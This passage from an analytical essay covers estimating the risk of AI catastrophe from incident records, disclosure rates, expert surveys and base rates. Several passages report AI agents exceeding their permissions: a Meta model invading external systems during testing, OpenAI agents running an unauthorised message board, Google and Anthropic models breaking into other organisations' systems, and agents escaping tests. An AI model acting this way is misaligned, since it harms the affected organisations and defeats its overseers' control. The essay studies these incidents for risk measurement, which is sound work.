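Counts based on news reports can also include the same event twice. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to write up incidents from the news. On 6 August it had two entries for what appears to be the same Meta incident. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes unauthorised access and changes to another company's systems. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred. A researcher who downloaded the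 entries without reading them would count two incidents and might rate their severity differently.

The same database can count famous incidents more than once, because they attract many articles, and it omits incidents that only a company's engineers know about. Dividing the total by a single value of d would not correct both errors. A forecaster interested in catastrophe would do better to ignore the annual total and examine the few entries that resemble the Hugging Face breach.

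### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has a much older way to learn about near-misses that only insiders see. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA removes identifying details before adding a report to the public database.

People who report gain some legal protection. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA was a natural choice to run the system because it has no power to punish anybody. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

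NASA tells users of the database not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how common a problem is, and the same warning applies to every list of near-misses. Reporting is voluntary, so people who report may differ from people who don't, and publicity about a hazard can produce more reports of it even if the hazard hasn't changed. If the system receives 500 reports of different events of one type, a researcher can conclude that at least about 500 such events happened, but can't tell how many went unreported.

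A similar system for AI would therefore give forecasters a better minimum and far more detail about how incidents develop, which would help them judge p. It would not give them λ, because a jump in reports after the system opened, or after a new law extended legal protection, might come entirely from people being more willing to report.

Anonymity would also be harder to arrange for AI companies than in aviation. A report of a pilot who descended below an assigned altitude could come from any of thousands of flights. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a report that one company's agents had spent a weekend inside a well-known AI platform would identify OpenAI even with the name removed. Combining many reports into yearly totals, as California plans to do, protects companies better but discards the details that make aviation's reports useful. Pilots who report mistakes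 mainly fear the regulator, but AI researchers may have more to fear from their employers, so the protection would have to cover employees as well as companies.

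## How should a forecaster of AI catastrophe use these records?

Few published forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on a count of near-misses. Most are probability estimates by experts or experienced forecasters, who do not have to show how past incidents affected their judgement. Gaps in the record can distort these forecasts too, because nobody can consider an incident they have never heard of.

### Forecasts from judgement

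The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). The median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median expert gave a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid.

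The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. By then OpenAI's agents had started their unauthorised message board, and models from Google and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. None of this was public, and the companies had noticed very little of it. The respondents therefore judged the danger without knowing about the most relevant incidents of that spring.

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 types of risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% if nobody takes further precautions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a figure of about one in five for dangerous AI capabilities. The survey counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe even if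 nobody died, so these figures are not comparable with the institute's 2% and 10%. The researchers also warn against adding the 24 figures, because the categories overlap.

Other papers reuse such judgements. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause in AI development, borrows two figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: a 75% chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed, and 40% under strict regulation. It labels both as illustrative judgements and also tries 25%. The 75% is still one estimate when it appears in both places, just as Gordievsky's account of Able Archer is still one account when many books repeat it.

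History influences these judgements, but people choose different history. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute spent eight weeks trying to get agreement between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group finished at a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics at 0.12%, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. Sceptics said they would change their minds if they saw real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, so disclosed near-misses could matter to them even without a calculation.

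### Attempts to use base rates

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) is the most thorough attempt to find base rates for AI catastrophe. It collects reference classes, which are sets of past events similar enough to the arrival of superhuman AI to suggest a starting probability. These include product recalls, threatening inventions, and extinctions that followed the arrival of a more intelligent species. The resulting probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on which classes are used and how they are combined.

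One of Freitas-Groff's classes came close to a count of near-misses. It consisted of the "critical" incidents in the AI Incident Database, which include cases in which many people almost died. About one in nine major AI companies had had such an incident, but only one in 2,900 of all AI companies since 1982, so the choice of denominator changed the rate by a factor of more than 300. Freitas-Groff then fitted curves to the number of victims in past incidents to estimate the chance that an incident would kill eight billion people. Some curves gave zero, and the most pessimistic gave about one in 76,000. None passed a test of fit, and he calls this class uninformative about extinction.

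The class of threatening inventions has the same problem as the nuclear record. No invention has killed everyone, so the calculation adds half a hypothetical extinction to the observed count of zero. The resulting risk estimate of 0.6% to 6% comes entirely from that addition.

Researchers who model particular AI harms use historical data more directly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Malcolm Murray and others published in 2025. Modellers take the baseline risk of something like a cyberattack from historical data, then ask experts how much an AI model would add at each step. The baseline is for attacks without AI, and it is becoming harder to measure as attackers use AI in ways that nobody records.

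### What transfers from the nuclear record

Forecasters can learn almost nothing about AI from the rate of nuclear near-misses, because AI agents escape from tests for reasons unrelated to faulty missile warnings or governments misreading each other. Wildeford's 5% figure for the chance of escalation doesn't apply to AI either, because it depends on officers and leaders who had to decide whether to launch.

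Engineering methods from nuclear power apply only partly to AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that reactor engineers can specify most failures in advance and assign a probability to each. General-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody has listed, so an event tree for AI is likely to lack some important branches.

Evidence about how institutions treat their own mistakes transfers better to AI, because the incentives are similar. The Pentagon's definition of an accident excluded most mistakes that damaged nothing, and Google kept quiet about three break-ins partly because they had done no harm. American and British officials denied accidents that would have embarrassed an ally, and AI companies likewise have to worry about customers and regulators. A forecaster should therefore expect d to be lower for incidents without a victim who can complain, and expect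 a company's first list of incidents to grow.

However, the nuclear record cannot supply the value of d for AI, and other fields give very different values. For 44% of the accidents on its final list, the Pentagon admitted at the time that nuclear weapons were involved. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft enter the American reporting system. That system receives reports through more than ten channels, and nobody is embarrassed to report a collision with wildlife. A company would find it harder to admit that a test got out of control, so 91% looks more like a ceiling for AI than a typical value.

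### A test with self-driving cars

California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these reports to check the news-based AI Incident Database.

The database had at most four self-driving incidents a month, and none in more than half of the months, while the state had up to 22 collisions a month. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, since journalists have little reason to cover minor collisions such as a scraped bumper. The weak correlation between the two counts is more worrying for forecasters. It was 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, and shifting one series by a few months to allow for late reporting did not raise it much.

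A forecaster could correct the database's average by dividing it by a single d, but this would not recover the trend. Abraham and colleagues used each record separately to sort every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two classifications matched in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

Mileage is also needed to tell whether the rate of incidents changed. The number of incidents in the database stayed flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while the number per million miles appeared to fall, though the fall was small enough to be chance.

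### Why AI rates go out of date

Most AI systems have no measure of use comparable to miles driven. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that outsiders rarely know how many people use a system or how many decisions it makes. If incidents double, outsiders cannot tell whether the models have become more dangerous or companies are running twice as many of them.

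The models also change faster than forecasters expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews 38 questions whose answers are now known. Participants underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it most.

Monitoring can change even faster, as it did when Anthropic found its three break-ins within about a day of starting to search.

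If the true rate of incidents doubles every six months, the coming year will have four times as many incidents as the past year, and a forecaster who copies the past year's rate will be too low by that factor. Averaging over a longer period, the usual remedy for a small count, makes this error worse. If three successive years had 1, 4 and 16 incidents, their average would be 7, and the next year would have 64.

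An AI forecaster may have to ask whether records from even a year ago still describe the present. Nuclear forecasters face a milder version of this problem. Wildeford, for example, could argue about whether 27 quiet years still described the present.

### One disclosed incident

Suppose the public learns about one serious incident inside an AI company in a year. If 90% of such incidents become public, the estimate of λ is 1/0.9, or about 1.1 a year. If only 10% do, it is 1/0.1, or 10 a year.

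These estimates ignore chance. A single known incident in one year is compatible with a long-run average of 0.025 to 5.6 known incidents a year (a 95% interval for a Poisson process). Dividing by d gives a range for λ of 0.03 to 6.2 if d is 90%, and 0.25 to 56 if d is 10%.

Chance therefore matters more than secrecy in this example. The top of the interval is about 220 times the bottom, while moving d from 90% to 10% changes the estimate by a factor of nine. Secrecy mattered more for Wildeford's nuclear incidents, because with ten incidents the top of the interval is only about four times the bottom.

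To get a probability of catastrophe, the forecaster also needs p. The next table gives the probability for one year, P = 1 − exp(−λp), at three invented values of p. It doesn't allow for chance in the count.

| Assumed d | λ a year | P if p is 0.1% | P if p is 1% | P if p is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.20% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |

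Estimating p from the same peaceful record would offset little of the rise in λ here, because the record is so short. Suppose the forecaster starts with a p of 1 in 100 and gives it as much weight as an estimate based on a hundred earlier incidents. Surviving one incident lowers p to about 1/101, and surviving ten lowers it to about 1/110. The estimated risk therefore still rises about eightfold when d falls from 90% to 10%.

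### From 233 incidents to 362

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) treats the AI Index totals of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025 as evidence that harm is accelerating. It also calls these totals severe underestimates, which is plausible but does not show that the true number is rising.

If the database captured 40% of incidents in 2024, the true total was 233/0.40, or about 583. If it captured 62% in 2025, the true total was 362/0.62, or about 584. The whole increase in recorded incidents could therefore come from better disclosure, with no change in λ. If the share instead fell from 40% to 30%, the true total more than doubled, to about 1,207.

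Chance is a poor explanation for the increase. If the counts followed a Poisson process, a difference of 129 would be more than five standard deviations. Real counts can vary more than they would under a Poisson process, as *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) found for incidents involving large language models, but they would have to vary much more for chance to explain the increase.

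Better disclosure can explain rising totals only up to a point, because d cannot exceed 100%. If the true number was 584 a year and the 2026 total is well above that, either λ must have risen or the database must have started accepting events it would previously have left out. Another 55% increase would bring the total to about 562, which disclosure alone could explain only if d rose to about 96%.

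### A procedure

A forecaster should define what counts as an incident before looking at totals. Even experts reading the same reports disagree about how serious an event was. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The forecaster also has to decide whether the break-ins during Irregular's tests count as eight incidents or one, and whether to count harms and near-misses together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, reports that its index mixes actual harms with attempts that companies stopped.

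A loose definition also lets in false cases, and dividing by d to correct for secrecy would multiply them. In the analysis of language-model incidents, an automated classifier sorted reports into categories, and only about 13% of its labels for one category were correct. A hundred entries in that category would include about 13 real incidents, and the forecaster would have to remove the rest before dividing by d.

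The forecaster next chooses a range for d and gives a reason for each end. A single value for the whole industry is unlikely to be right, since Anthropic published a type of incident that Google did not. As with nuclear incidents, internal logs would narrow the range most. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) likewise recommends getting audit data from the organisations that run AI systems.

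Recent counts need a correction for delay. The average delay for self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database was 170 days. If delays at AI companies followed an exponential distribution with that average, only about 59% of the past year's incidents would be public by now, compared with 95% of the previous year's. A steady rate of incidents would look like a fall of almost 40%. The forecaster should also allow for incidents that never become public.

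The forecaster should also state where p comes from. Disclosed incidents alone support only a very wide range. If companies disclose ten incidents, one of which did serious harm, and keep ten more secret, the share of all twenty that did serious harm could be anything from 1 in 20 to 11 in 20.

A forecaster can also break p into steps and find evidence for each one. Hellman does this for nuclear war, sometimes with very little evidence. In 1999 a British general in Kosovo refused an American general's order because he feared it would start a fight with Russian troops. Hellman suggests 50% as a first estimate of the chance that another officer would have obeyed, because one of the two generals thought the risk was worth taking. A forecaster of AI catastrophe could instead test how often operators notice an escaped agent in time to stop it, and would then have many more than two cases to work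 from.

Some routes to catastrophe may have no precedent. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns against inferring future dangers only from past ones. It proposes that analysts write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate how often each might happen and what it would cost. These estimates would still be judgements, but they would cover events that incident counts cannot include.

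A forecaster needs no extra multiplier for the anthropic shadow unless they are prepared to defend the narrow reference class it requires. Even then, the multiplier would so far make little difference for AI. If one theory gave AI a 1% chance of killing everyone by the end of 2026 and another gave it no chance, our survival would favour the second by only 1.01 to 1. The forecast is therefore almost the same whether we count that evidence or ignore it.

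The forecaster should report which input adds the most uncertainty to the estimate. In the example with one disclosed incident, chance variation in the count can change the estimate by a factor of 220, the range for p by a factor of 50, and the range for d by a factor of nine. With ten incidents, p would matter most, so studying escalation would help more than finding further incidents.

Changing one input at a time can miss some of the danger, because more capable agents may both escape more often and do more damage. Suppose next year's models are equally likely to be weak, with λ = 1 and p = 0.1%, or strong, with λ = 10 and p = 5%. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.25, but multiplying the average λ by the average p gives only 0.14. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models contain this kind of error because their inputs are assumed to be independent.

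### The objection that the numbers are falsely precise

Critics can object that this procedure multiplies several guesses into something that looks like a measurement. The choice of reference class makes the problem worse. Freitas-Groff describes the complaint that such forecasts end in "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with different precedents and both end up arguing from intuition anyway.

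The objection is right about any single figure. Nobody should quote the 5.4% in the table above without the rest of the table, which runs from 0.11% to 39% and still does not account for random variation in the count. A range that wide cannot show whether the danger is tolerable. The ends of the range are also uncertain, because nobody has measured whether d for serious AI incidents is above 10%. *A pragmatic classification framework* treats it as a valid result when analysts find the evidence too weak for even an order-of-magnitude estimate, as they sometimes will.

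But an argument without numbers still relies on guesses. Someone who argues that AI must be fairly safe because there was only one serious incident last year has assumed that d is close to 1. Writing the assumption down lets other people challenge it. Freitas-Groff similarly argues that using reference classes at least shows which precedents a person has to rely on to reach a high or low figure.

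Rough numbers can also help people decide what to do before they know the probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends preparing for a range of futures and choosing in advance which events should trigger a reassessment. If an average of one serious incident a year had become public, the chance of five or more in a single year would be about 0.4%, assuming they were independent. A regulator could decide now to demand the companies' internal logs if five became public in a year. The logs would help the regulator tell whether incidents had become more common or companies had become more open about them.
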